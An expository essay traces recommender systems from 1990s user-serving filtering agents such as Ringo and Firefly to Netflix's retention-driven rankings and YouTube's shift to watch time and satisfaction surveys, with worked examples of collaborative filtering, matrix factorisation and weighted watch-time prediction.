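# How recommendation moved from agents serving the user to platforms ranking for engagement and revenue

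## The filtering agents of the 1990s and whom they served

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a particular person, such as films, songs, news stories, products or friends' posts. Researchers built the first ones in the early 1990s, and many of them pictured an assistant that would belong to its user, learn that person's tastes and filter incoming material accordingly. Today, a company such as Netflix, Facebook, Google or Amazon usually runs the ranking on its own machines, observes what people do there, and chooses the ranking's goal, which may be viewing time, renewed subscriptions, sales or advertising revenue. One ranking can serve both the user and the company, but their interests conflict when the item the user would choose on reflection is not the one that earns the company the most.

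### Information overload and the personal assistant

Early researchers focused on information overload, in which more material reaches people than they can look through to find what they want. In *Social Information Filtering*, Shardanand and Maes (1995) observed that newspaper editors and bookshops had always done much of the filtering, and expected electronic distribution to weaken that barrier. Readers of Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups older than the web, already faced some of this overload.

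Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, proposed a remedy in a 1994 article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". Its abstract, which Elon University keeps in a database of early predictions about the internet, describes a program that acts as a "personal assistant" and learns both from its user and "from agents assisting other users". Ordinary software acted only on command, but Maes wanted programs that would also start tasks themselves, as a human assistant does after a few months in the job.

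Brandeis University's *Agents*, a set of course notes on Maes's article, sets out the two difficulties she saw: how an agent becomes competent enough to help, and why the user should trust it. People could already write their own rules, for example to sort mail, but the result was only as good as their programming. Engineers could instead build in expert knowledge, but this took great labour and left the user depending on a stranger's program without knowing its limits. Maes's agent would start with very little knowledge and learn from four sources: observing and imitating the user, the user's approval or disapproval, explicit instructions, and advice from other agents. She thought this would work where each person's behaviour was repetitive but differed from other people's.

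Her group built several prototypes. The 1995 MIT News article *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* describes a mail program called Maxims that tracked how its user dealt with messages. Once trained, it suggested an action for each new message in an extra column. Another prototype, NewT, gave each user a small set of agents for Usenet, perhaps one for politics and one for sport, which looked for patterns in what the person read and fetched more like it. Such programs are filtering agents, which learn one person's interests and select or rank information for that person.

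Such software worked unevenly, according to the results collected in *Interface agents*, Middleton's 2001 survey of the field. A mail filter called MailCat included the right folder among its three suggestions 80 to 98 per cent of the time. A calendar agent averaged 47 per cent accuracy, too low to leave it unattended, and users of a program called Open Sesame! followed 2 of its 129 suggestions.

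In a late-1990s interview with the online magazine Edge, Maes compared a software agent to a travel agent or an estate agent. She said that "they work for you", know some of your preferences, and may still not do the job quite as you would have. The principal is the party on whose behalf an agent or a ranking system acts, and whose goals its builders made it serve. For Maes, the principal was the user. But the human trades she named had long had trouble over whom the agent served, since airlines and hotels paid commission to travel agents, and an estate agent usually works for the seller.

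### What the agents learned from

An agent needs evidence of what its user likes. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user deliberately gives, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the software treats as a sign of preference, such as a click, a purchase or time spent watching. Maes's agents used both. She described to Edge an agent that detects that its user reads every article about Apple and offers to highlight future ones. A more careful version would also ask whether the user had liked the article, since it might be something "you didn't like even though you read it", which is hard to detect from behaviour alone.

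Middleton noted that monitoring is the least intrusive way to learn about a user but generally the hardest, and that ratings usually support better learning but require effort, often a lot of it. *GroupLens* (1997) describes a system for recommending Usenet articles in which rating had to take a single keystroke, because readers would spend very little time on it.

One person's ratings also give no direct information about items that person has never tried. Collaborative filtering fills the gap by predicting what a person will like from the ratings or behaviour of people with similar tastes. It needs no information about the items themselves, such as how a piece of music sounds. Suppose that Ann, Ben and Carla rate three musicians on a scale from 1 to 7. Ann gives them 7, 2 and 6, Ben gives 6, 1 and 7, and Carla gives 2, 7 and 1. Ann has never heard a fourth musician, whom Ben rates at 6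 and Carla at 2. The plain average of those two scores is 4, but it takes no account of whose tastes are closer to Ann's. The program therefore first measures how much her ratings differ from theirs. They differ from Ben's by one point each time, which makes the mean squared difference 1, and from Carla's by five points each time, which makes it 25. If the program weights each person in inverse proportion to that difference, Ben counts 25 times as much as Carla and the prediction for Ann is about 5.8. If it excludes anyone whose tastes are too different, Carla drops out and the prediction is 6.

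The developers of Tapestry, an earlier system whose users had to know for themselves whose opinions to ask for, coined the term "collaborative filtering". In *Recommender Systems*, Resnick and Varian (1997) preferred the broader term of their title, partly because the people whose opinions the software combines may never know of each other.

Shardanand and Maes used the method in Ringo, a music service that they opened to the public in July 1994 and that had 2,100 users by September. To test it, they took 1,000 users' profiles, hid a fifth of the ratings and tried to predict them. Guessing each artist's average score gave an average error of 1.3 points, or 1.8 points for artists whom people loved or hated. The best all-round version of collaborative filtering cut those errors to 1.1 and 1.2 and could make a prediction for 91 per cent of the hidden ratings. The improvement was therefore greatest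 for the artists people felt strongly about, where recommendations are most useful. Ringo's predictions were poor in its first weeks, and users wrote in to complain, but the predictions improved as more people joined. Shardanand and Maes concluded that such a system may need a "critical mass" of data before it becomes useful.

To turn predictions into a ranking, someone has to decide what belongs at the top. The ranking objective is the quantity that the builders of a ranking system set it to maximise. In Ringo this was, in effect, the user's enjoyment. The researchers told people to rate artists only by how much they liked listening to them, and the program suggested others they would probably enjoy. On request it would also list artists the user was likely to hate, which would have been of little use to anyone selling records.

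The same arithmetic can be used for a different objective, since nothing in the technique determines whom it serves. Gary Robinson's patent *Automated Collaborative Filtering in World Wide Web Advertising*, first filed in December 1995, describes using it to choose which advertisement to show. The system would try out a new advertisement and check how many people in the viewer's "community" had chosen to see more information about it. It used clicks in place of ratings and measured response to advertising instead of enjoyment.

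### Four questions to ask of a ranking

John Brockman, who interviewed Maes for Edge, objected that agents at the Media Lab were pure research, while corporations with things to sell would build the ones people used. He said users would end up being served by the agent of a search company or a bookseller unless they configured their own or hired a service under their strict control. Maes replied that the information in an agent is "yours and only yours". She pointed to the Open Profiling Standard, a proposal from Netscape and Firefly, the company she had co-founded. Microsoft later joined the proposal. Under the standard, a person's browser would store their profile and release parts of it to a website only with their approval.

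That answers the concern about privacy but leaves much of Brockman's objection unanswered. A shopper could control every item in their profile and still willingly give the profile to a bookseller's program that ranks books by profit margin.

Control of the data and control of the objective are separate, so it helps to ask four questions about each system: who sets the ranking objective, who holds the preference data, who pays for the system, and how easily the user can leave without losing the history that made the recommendations good. With an ideal personal agent, the user sets the objective, holds the data and pays for the system, and can leave by simply switching the program off. Real systems are mixed. A company may own the data and the software yet depend on its users' subscriptions for income. Users who can leave easily have some influence over a company even if it controls everything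 else.

Whereas Brockman expected outsiders to own the agent, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier warned that they could corrupt even an agent that its user owned. *Agents of Alienation*, his essay from the mid-1990s, argued that if people came to see the world through agents, advertising would turn into "the art of controlling agents", by bribery or hacking. The essay's main complaint, though, was that people would simplify themselves to fit the software's model of them. Lanier returned to advertising in *My Problem with Agents*, where he predicted that advertisers would study how agents worked in order to attract them, and that ordinary people without that knowledge would become invisible.

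### How far the early systems met the ideal

The working systems of the 1990s fell some way short of a user-owned agent. In Maes's 1994 proposal, each user had an agent that memorised their likes and dislikes and took recommendations from other agents with similar records. Ringo instead kept everyone's profiles on a central server, and users sent in their ratings by e-mail or, later, through a website. Some pooling was hard to avoid because the method compares many people's ratings. The US National Science Foundation and a Media Lab consortium called News in the Future funded Ringo, so it did not have to earn money from users or advertisers, and its builders could aim at enjoyment alone.

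Media Lab researchers founded Firefly in March 1995, under the name Agents Inc., to turn this work into a business. The online magazine Salon (1997) described it as an "advertising-driven Web site". Advertisers could ask to reach everyone who liked techno, or could combine taste with other details. The company's director of communications gave the example of sporty men in the Midwest who liked R.E.M. and wanted to buy T-shirts. Firefly told the magazine that advertisers reached groups and never saw an individual's record. By then it had issued 3 million "passports", its word for a member's record of tastes and personal details.

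Firefly also sold its technology to other companies. *Firefly Network*, a Stanford business-school case by Brynjolfsson and Charlet (1998), described the product as software that online businesses use to gather information about their customers and deliver personalised information in return. On that description, the paying customer is the business. Firefly and Yahoo still used the older vocabulary in a joint press release, which described Firefly's members using "their agent" to get recommendations, on a site that Firefly had set up as a branded destination.

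Firefly Network told the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, in 1997 that its recommendations came solely from members' ratings and not from the company "or its advertisers". Nothing described above shows that it sold them. Members could use an alias, edit or delete their profile at any time, and cancel their account. These terms were good by the standards of the time, and perhaps by later standards, and two privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, rated Firefly's policies highly.

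Firefly still set the terms. It stored the profiles and used them for recommendations, personalised advertising and market research, and it reserved the right to change or discontinue the service without notice. A member's alias worked on any site that used Firefly's technology, so the profile was portable, but only within Firefly's network. Even the Open Profiling Standard drew the objection that it served merchants first. Donna Hoffman, a marketing professor at Vanderbilt University, welcomed it but told Salon that the companies had "standardized the collection of consumer data that can be shared across sites", which she thought was not the same as protecting privacy.

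The contrast between past agents that served users and present platforms that serve themselves is somewhat overstated. Ringo and Firefly did have an objective close to the user's own, since they were built to predict what a person would say they liked. But users' ownership of their agents was largely an aspiration, which later designers took up again with user-held profiles, records of taste that a person controls and can carry between services.

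Microsoft announced in April 1998 that it would buy Firefly (Microsoft, 1998). Firefly's chief executive presented the sale as "placing people in control of their personal information". Microsoft wanted the company largely for its identity technology, which became the basis of the Passport sign-in system, and the Firefly site closed in 1999. Maes later told Steven Johnson, in *Intelligent Agent. How Pattie Maes almost invented social media*, that her group had collected data about people to help them, and had been "a little bit naive" about how others would use the idea.

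## Netflix: from predicting star ratings to keeping subscribers

Netflix began by mailing rented DVDs to subscribers and asking them to rate films from one to five stars. Like Ringo, a music service of the 1990s, its early recommender tried to predict how much each person would like something they had not yet tried. Netflix later changed that objective but kept much of the mathematics. By 2015 it judged its rankings by how much members watched and whether they kept paying. Because its users were also its paying customers, Netflix is a good test of whether a platform that sets its own objective can still serve its users.

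### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever could predict its customers' ratings with an error 10 per cent smaller than that of its own program, Cinematch. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that Netflix released about 100 million ratings, which 480,189 anonymous customers had given to 17,770 films between 1998 and 2005. A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have 8.5 billion cells, almost 99 per cent of them empty. Contestants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix held back. Netflix published each team's score on half of these and used the other half to decide the prize, so that nobody could win by adjusting an entry until its public score improved.

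The contest measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Suppose a customer gives four films 5, 3, 4 and 1 stars, and a program had predicted 4.5, 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The errors are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and their squares are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. The squares average 0.75, which has a square root of about 0.87 stars. Because squaring penalises large errors heavily, the one bad prediction accounts for three-quarters of the total squared error. That prediction was for a film the customer disliked and would never have wanted near the top of a list, but root-mean-square error gives such a film the same weight as a favourite.

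Assuming that every user would give a film its average rating produced an error of about 1.05 stars. Cinematch's error was 0.9525 and the target was 0.8572, so the million-dollar prize was for an improvement of less than a tenth of a star. More than 50,000 people took part. In July 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted an entry with an error of 0.8567, which was 10.06 per cent lower than Cinematch's. Twenty minutes later a rival team, The Ensemble, matched it to the four decimal places that the rules allowed, and the earlier entry won.

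Feuerverger and colleagues thought that a 10 per cent improvement was close to the best anyone could do with these data, partly because people do not rate consistently. Netflix planned a second contest but cancelled it for fear of legal consequences, after researchers argued that outsiders might be able to identify some of the customers.

### Matrix factorisation

Ringo compared people with one another directly, as in the example of Ann, Ben and Carla. The most successful entries for the Netflix Prize relied heavily on another form of collaborative filtering, matrix factorisation, which describes every film and every person by a short list of numbers called factors. A film's numbers record how much of each quality it has, and a person's numbers record how much they like that quality. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, who were all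 on the winning team, give a formula that with two factors comes to this:

predicted rating = average + film's bias + person's bias + (q₁ × p₁ + q₂ × p₂)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the film's factors, and p₁ and p₂ are the person's. In their example, the average rating of all films is 3.7 stars, people rate *Titanic* 0.5 stars above average, and a critical viewer named Joe rates films 0.3 stars below average. The program would therefore predict that Joe gives *Titanic* 3.9 stars, before adjusting for his particular tastes.

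Suppose the first factor measures how serious a film is and the second how unconventional. *Titanic* might have 0.5 on the first and −1 on the second, while Joe's liking for the two qualities might be 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplying each pair gives 0.2 and −0.6, which add up to −0.4, so the prediction falls to 3.5 stars. It falls because *Titanic* is conventional, and Joe likes serious films only a little but unconventional ones more.

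The program learns these numbers from the ratings. In the simplest procedure, it predicts a rating it already has, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the numbers for that film and that person to reduce it. It repeats this for every rating in the data. A penalty on large numbers stops the program from fitting them too closely to the few ratings that some people have given. When Koren and colleagues applied the method to the Netflix data, using only the ratings, one of the two main factors separated lowbrow comedies and horror films, such as *Freddy vs. Jason*, from serious dramas such as *Sophie's Choice*. The other separated mainstream films such as *Armageddon* from quirky independent ones such as *Punch-Drunk Love*.

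### What Netflix used, and how streaming changed the problem

Netflix engineers Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explained in *Netflix Recommendations* what the company did with the results. The team that led after the first year had spent more than 2,000 hours on a combination of 107 algorithms. Netflix took the best two, matrix factorisation, which had an error of 0.8914, and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine, which had an error of 0.8990. Combining them reduced the error to 0.88, which achieved about three-quarters of the improvement the prize required. Netflix had to rework both to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and to take account of new ratings as members added them. It was still using both in 2012.

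Netflix never used the final winning Netflix Prize entry, which blended hundreds of models. Its engineers tested some of the new methods on past data and decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of putting them into service.

By then Netflix also had a different problem to solve, because it had started streaming in 2007. DVD customers chose films for the coming days or weeks, and they chose carefully because an exchange took more than a day. Netflix got no feedback while they watched. Streaming customers want a film now and can try several before settling on one. Netflix can record whether they finish it, so implicit feedback, which had been scarce, became plentiful.

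Predicted ratings were also of limited use because they estimate what a person will think of a film after watching it, and give little indication of whether they will choose it on a weekday evening. Amatriain and Basilico described the rating as one component among many, including popularity, novelty and variety. They wrote that the business objective was to maximise members' satisfaction and the share who renewed each month, which "correlates well with maximizing consumption of video content". They therefore gave the highest scores to titles that a member was most likely to play and enjoy, whereas the Prize had covered only enjoyment.

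### A page of rows, tested on subscribers

*The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written by two Netflix executives, describes how the company arranged the whole homepage. Netflix's research suggested that a typical member lost interest after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles. The homepage had about 40 rows, with up to 75 titles in each. One algorithm ranked the entire catalogue for each member and supplied the genre rows, so two people could see completely different films under "Suspenseful Movies". Other algorithms picked out a member's few best matches, titles similar to something they had watched, short-lived trends, and programmes they had left unfinished.

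Another algorithm then chose the rows from tens of thousands of candidates and ordered them. It balanced relevance against variety because several people often share an account and even one person's mood changes from night to night.

Netflix used A/B tests to decide whether a new version was better, randomly assigning members to different versions and comparing what they did. The tests usually lasted two to six months, and the main outcome was retention, the share of members who kept their subscription. Because the company's income came "exclusively" from monthly fees and members could easily cancel, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt considered maximising revenue much the same as maximising value to members. They also distrusted intuition. For example, when comparing two lists of titles similar to the series *House of Cards*, people tended to prefer the one that included the original version, but a list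 with more popular titles did better in the test.

Retention is difficult to test because it hardly changes. If half the members in a test stayed, Netflix needed about 2 million people in each group to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Viewing time is more sensitive and tends to rise with retention, so Netflix used it as a second measure. Many changes increased viewing without any detectable effect on retention. When retention rose without more viewing, the engineers assumed it was chance and ran the test again, and the gain usually disappeared.

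That was reasonable statistical practice, but it made viewing time almost a requirement. A change that helped people find one good film and then stop watching would have been harder to justify than one that kept them watching.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt estimated that recommendations influenced about 80 per cent of the hours people streamed, with search accounting for the rest. They thought personalisation and recommendations together saved Netflix more than $1 billion a year by reducing cancellations, which meant it had fewer members to replace. They did not publish the calculation.

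The 80 per cent figure measures how people reached what they watched, and much of that viewing would have happened anyway. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a study of Netflix viewing data, estimated how much viewing would be lost under other ranking methods, using a model of viewers' choices that was checked against a randomised experiment. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* explains that Netflix routinely varies parts of the homepage at random, so researchers can see what people choose when offered different titles. According to the model, viewing would fall by 12 per cent if Netflix ranked by popularity, and by 4 per cent if it went back to matrix factorisation, the technique of the Prize years. Matrix factorisation would therefore still provide most of the current system's benefit over popularity ranking. The estimates cover time spent watching but don't measure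 how much people valued the extra hours.

### From stars to thumbs

In April 2017 Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, and the predicted star rating beside each title with a percentage match. A thumbs-down removes a title from that member's homepage. Netflix explained in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that it made the change because many members misunderstood the stars. Star ratings on Netflix were meant to improve the member's own suggestions, rather than contribute to a public average as they do on shopping and restaurant sites.

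Netflix had tested the thumbs on hundreds of thousands of members in 2016, and they drew three times as many ratings as stars, the trade magazine Variety reported. This measured how much feedback members gave, not whether the recommendations improved. A thumb also carries less information than a star rating, because it does not separate a film someone liked from one they loved.

Netflix also had doubts about what the stars meant. Todd Yellin, its vice-president of product, told reporters that members rated documentaries higher than silly films but watched the silly films more often. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes him comparing five stars for a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three stars for the latest Adam Sandler film with the fact that "you'd watch the Adam Sandler movie 10 times more frequently". Yellin thought the viewing mattered more,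 and Netflix gave less weight to stated preference, meaning what people say they want rather than what their behaviour suggests.

Yellin had a point. If people use stars to record how much they admire a film, a list of their highest predicted ratings will be full of films they keep putting off. But play counts are ambiguous too. One commenter on Variety's report described playing "fluff" repeatedly in the background but watching something good only once, with full attention. Someone may also watch light comedies every night and wish they watched fewer. Their viewing can't express that wish, so a ranking that learns from what they watch will offer them more comedies.

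### Training for long-term satisfaction

Netflix's engineers have since tried to optimise for more than the next click. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, call retention their "north star" but consider it impractical to optimise alone. They train the ranking on a proxy reward, a score for each recommendation based on what the member does with it. The simplest version counts only whether the member plays the title. Another example combines playing the title, finishing it and giving it a thumbs-up, so explicit feedback can still be part of the objective.

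The choice of score can change which title ranks higher. Suppose a play earns one point, and finishing and a thumbs-up earn two points each (these weights are invented). Netflix shows two titles to 100 members each. The first has an enticing picture, so 30 people start it, but only 3 finish it and 1 gives it a thumbs-up, which adds up to 38 points. Only 20 people start the second, but 15 finish it and 10 give it a thumbs-up, which adds up to 70. The first title would rank higher on plays alone, but the second ranks higher on the combined score. Pan and colleagues warn that too much emphasis on clicks promotes "clickbaity" items at the expense of long-term satisfaction.

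Much of this feedback arrives late or never. A member may take weeks to finish a series, and many never give a thumbs up or down. Waiting would leave the ranking out of date, so the engineers use another model to predict the missing responses from what the member has done so far, and they include those predictions in the reward.

Netflix then checks its models with live A/B tests. Models that predict better on past data often do no better in these tests, and sometimes do worse. Pan and colleagues say this usually happens because the proxy does not quite match long-term satisfaction, so they revise the proxy. But they also judge satisfaction largely from behaviour, reasoning that satisfied members should stay.

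Netflix used to build a separate recommendation model for each purpose, and engineers prepared slightly different versions of the same viewing records for each one, according to a talk by Yesu Feng of Netflix (AI Engineer, 2025). The company has moved towards a shared foundation model, a large model that learns from members' histories and that other teams can adapt. According to the software company ZenML, it learns to predict a member's next interaction, much as a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Engineers can then train it further for a particular product. Because the initial training teaches the model to predict what members will do, regardless of what they think of it afterwards, Netflix would have to address lasting satisfaction in the later training.

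Netflix's newer GenRec system starts from an open-source language model and takes a member's history as text. In live tests, it did better than the existing ranker on both short-term and long-term measures, according to thenote.app's *GenRec*, a summary of the engineers' work.

### Whether the subscription aligns Netflix with its members

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt's case for retention is somewhat persuasive. Netflix sets the objective and holds the viewing history, but members can cancel in any month, and a service that wasted their evenings would eventually lose them. A tempting picture may get more clicks, but it will not improve retention in a six-month test if people regret what they watched and cancel.

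Still, a renewal shows only that someone did not cancel. They may be staying for one series, or for their children, or because they have not got round to leaving. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt noted that much of the small monthly loss of members came from failed payments rather than decisions to cancel. Retention therefore rewards habit as well as satisfaction. A change can also make recommendations slightly worse for members without causing enough cancellations for even a very large test to detect. Viewing time is a more sensitive measure, but Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge that counting hours gives far too much credit to long television series over films.

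Netflix also makes some of what it recommends. Its own series are less widely available on rival services than films that several companies can license, so a member who becomes attached to one has a reason to stay. Promoting that series could improve retention even when a licensed film would suit the member better that evening. If Netflix ranked its own titles by more favorable rules than it applied to others, this would be self-preferencing.

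Boykis, who writes the newsletter Normcore Tech, uses Netflix as an example of "business bias" in recommendations. In 2012, Amatriain and Basilico had written that Netflix recommended a title because it matched a member's tastes, not "because it suits our business needs". Neither account includes measurements. A convincing test would compare how prominently Netflix places its own titles and licensed titles that the same member is equally likely to enjoy, but outsiders lack the data to run it.

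The argument from subscriptions has weakened since November 2022, when Netflix launched a cheaper tier with advertisements. The online notes *Internal • Netflix* reproduce a passage in which the company describes the tier as a way to attract members at a lower price and give advertisers access to "deeply engaged audiences". A member on a plan without advertisements pays the same fee for watching 10 hours a month as for watching 40. On the tier with advertisements, if the number shown per hour is constant, a member who watches 40 hours sees four times as many as one who watches 10, so Netflix can sell more advertising.

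It is unclear whether this has affected the ranking of films and series. Almost two years after the launch, Pan and colleagues still gave retention as the overall goal. They mentioned advertising only to say that clicks may be a reasonable reward when the system is choosing which advertisement to show. But Netflix can no longer argue, as its executives did in 2015, that its revenue comes exclusively from subscriptions, and it now has a direct financial reason to want subscribers on the cheaper tier to watch for longer.

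## YouTube: from star ratings to watch time

YouTube, which Google owns, has had a direct financial interest in viewing hours for most of its history, because it earns most of its money from advertising and most of its viewers pay nothing. Netflix has had such an interest only since 2022. YouTube also shows most clearly how recommender systems moved from explicit to implicit feedback. It gave up star ratings in 2010 and began ranking videos by viewing time in 2012. Within a few years it was asking viewers for ratings again, through surveys, because viewing time did not fully reflect what people valued.

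### Reading time as a rating

The idea of learning people's interests from their behaviour is older than YouTube. In *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval*, Morita and Shinoda (1994) objected that filtering software made people describe their own interests, which gave more work to users who already had too much to read. They proposed monitoring readers' behaviour instead.

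Morita and Shinoda followed eight people reading Usenet messages for six weeks. Oard and Kim report in *Modeling Information Content Using Observable Behavior* (2001) that the time a person spent on a message closely tracked the rating they gave it. Morita and Shinoda then ran a simulation that treated every message read for more than 20 seconds as relevant. A filter built on those messages missed fewer relevant items and let through fewer irrelevant ones than a filter built on messages readers had rated as relevant.

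The experiment had only eight participants, but the GroupLens researchers repeated it with volunteers who were using Usenet normally, and found that recommendations based on reading time could be nearly as accurate as those based on ratings. But the 20-second rule did not hold for other material. A study in 2000 found that people spent longer on the abstracts of relevant journal articles, and that they printed many relevant articles after only a short look.

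Oard and Kim, in *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (1998), had already asked whether behaviour could replace ratings. They listed many signals besides reading time, such as buying, bookmarking, printing, forwarding and replying, and described two ways of using them. A program can estimate the rating a reader would have given, then use it to predict other people's ratings. Or it can predict how a person will behave towards a new item, then infer the item's value from that behaviour. One early Usenet filter had in effect skipped the final step, because it was built on the assumption that the longer people would read something, the more they wanted it. YouTube's ranking later relied on much the same assumption.

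### Why behaviour replaced the stars

In September 2009 YouTube published a chart of viewers' star ratings under the title *Five Stars Dominate Ratings*. The overwhelming majority of videos had five stars, one star was a distant second, and hardly any had two, three or four. YouTube concluded that people were using the ratings as a "seal of approval", and asked readers whether a thumbs-up and thumbs-down would work better. eWeek later quoted a YouTube manager as saying that more than 90 per cent of videos had five stars.

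Because almost every rating was five stars, the ratings were of little use for ranking. Most viewers also gave no rating, which could mean that they were bored, mildly enjoyed the video or never rated anything. YouTube switched to likes and dislikes in March 2010, seven years before Netflix introduced its thumbs. In *Blame Me For YouTube's 'Dislike' Option*, Walk (2021) recalls that the team recommended removing the thumbs-down as well during the 2010 redesign, probably in part because it was already distressing video creators. Walk argued successfully for keeping it.

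Thumbs were quicker to use than stars, but they still depended on viewers making an effort that viewing history didn't require. Google's engineers later said they trained YouTube's recommender on what people watched, even though they also had thumbs and survey answers, because there was orders of magnitude more viewing history and it covered obscure videos that hardly anyone had rated.

Viewing records cannot simply replace ratings in the Netflix Prize methods, though. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) explains why, drawing on work on a television recommender that had no ratings. The records contain no clear dislikes, since someone who never watched a programme may not have heard of it. They are also noisy, because a television can be on while the viewer is asleep. And, as with play counts at Netflix, a higher number does not always mean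 that the viewer liked the programme more.

Their solution was to replace the rating with two numbers. Preference is 1 if the person has watched any of the programme and 0 if they have not. Confidence measures how far the program should trust that 1 or 0, and they calculated it as

c = 1 + αr

where r is the number of times the person has watched the programme and α is a constant, which worked well at 40. Someone who watched 70 per cent of a programme has an r of 0.7, so the confidence is 1 + 40 × 0.7 = 29. For someone who watched it twice it is 81. For someone who never watched it, the preference is 0 and the confidence only 1.

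The program then learns factors for people and programmes much as in the Netflix Prize, except that it multiplies each squared error by the confidence. Suppose it predicts a preference of 0.5 in all three cases. Each squared error is 0.25, but the penalties after multiplying are 7.25, 20.25 and 0.25. The program therefore adjusts its factors most for the programme watched twice and very little for the one never watched.

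The calculation has to include the unwatched programmes. Without them, every preference in the data would be 1, and the program could score perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything. Including them can mean processing billions of pairs of people and programmes. Hu and colleagues made that manageable by fixing the programmes' factors while they calculated the best factors for each person, then doing the reverse, and repeating both steps about ten times.

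The method's obvious weakness is that it counts giving up on a programme as liking it. A viewer who turns off after a tenth of the programme gets a preference of 1, with a confidence of 5. Hu and colleagues suggested that a minimum viewing time could deal with this. They were careful to use the amount of viewing only as a measure of confidence, whereas YouTube would soon make it the goal of its recommendations.

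### From views to watch time

Before 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to produce views, which meant clicks. This favoured videos with misleading titles or pictures. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineer who led much of this work, gives an example in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021). A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match clicks on one promising video after another and finds people in their bedrooms talking about the match, but each click still counts as a view.

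YouTube changed its suggested videos in March 2012 to favour those that increased viewing time. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) shows that daily views immediately fell by about 20 per cent. YouTube extended the change to its search results that October and summed up the effect as "less clicking, more watching".

In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a statement to video makers that August, YouTube gave two main justifications. When viewers watch more, it "signals to us that they're happier", and it creates more opportunities to earn revenue for YouTube's partners, the video makers who share in its advertising income. The link to revenue is fairly direct, since longer viewing leaves room for more advertisements. YouTube inferred viewers' happiness from their behaviour, and offered no separate evidence for it in the statement.

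Under the new objective, YouTube also wanted suggestions that would increase the time viewers spent on the next video and the ones after it. It warned video makers that shortening their videos so that more people finished them would not help, because YouTube valued a video's contribution to a longer session.

Ranking by watch time was very probably better for viewers than ranking by clicks. A person who abandons a video after ten seconds has usually not found what they wanted, which click counts don't show. YouTube was willing to lose a fifth of its views, which shows some commitment to fixing the problem, but it gave up less than that figure suggests because total viewing time rose immediately.

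*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes YouTube's system at the time, which used two neural networks. The first narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred candidates for each viewer. The second ranked the candidates by expected watch time, the average time people would spend on a video each time YouTube showed it to them, counting zero when they ignored it.

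To predict watch time, the engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no questions. It normally learns the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicks divided by the number of non-clicks. In the weighted version, each click counts in proportion to the time watched and each non-click counts once, as srome explains in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*.

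Suppose YouTube shows a video to 100 people, and 5 of them click and watch for 10 minutes each. The ordinary odds of a click are 5 to 95, but weighting each click by minutes watched makes them 50 to 95, or 0.53. That is close to the true average of 0.50 minutes per showing. The weighted odds are always slightly too high because the divisor is the 95 people who did not click instead of all 100, but this matters little when clicks are rare. Another video has a more tempting thumbnail, so 20 people click, but each leaves after a minute. Its weighted odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Ranking by clicks would put this video first, but ranking by expected watch time puts it second.

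The engineers also trained the system on the same number of examples from each user, so that a small group of very active viewers would not dominate what it learned. They acknowledged that they "rarely obtain the ground truth of user satisfaction." The final test of a new model was a live experiment that measured clicks, watch time and other forms of engagement.

### Bringing the ratings back

YouTube told Fortune (2019) that it had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from viewer surveys, sharing, likes and dislikes. Goodrow explained the change by saying that not all watch time is equal. He admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and wrote that YouTube did not want viewers to regret the time they spent.

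YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. It checks the predictions against real answers that it kept out of the training.

YouTube abandoned this same scale in 2010, but the survey reaches viewers who might never have rated anything unprompted. That should reduce the old bias towards people with strong feelings, though some viewers will always ignore the survey.

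*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Google engineers about a large video platform, divides the ranking system's objectives into engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. A single neural network predicts all of these. It contains several smaller networks, called experts, and each prediction uses its own mixture of them, so that learning to predict clicks does not interfere too much with learning to predict likes. A formula with weights chosen by the engineers then combines the predictions into one score, which Elfrink (2019), in *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video*, describes as a weighted combination.

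Zhao and colleagues also had to separate a viewer's interest in a video from the effect of its position in the list. People are more likely to click on whatever is at the top, so training on clicks may reinforce the system's previous choices even if they were poor. The engineers used a separate part of the model to account for position.

The interests of the viewer and the company can diverge in the choice of weights. A short video that people love will outrank a long one they merely sit through only if satisfaction has enough weight. *Learned Ranking Function* (2024) describes an attempt to reduce the guesswork in setting weights by choosing a whole set of recommendations for its effect on long-term satisfaction. Earlier methods usually assumed that someone who left the page had no further value, but a person who closes one list may come back through search or the homepage. The newer method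 therefore credits a set of videos only with the value it adds beyond what would be expected if the viewer left.

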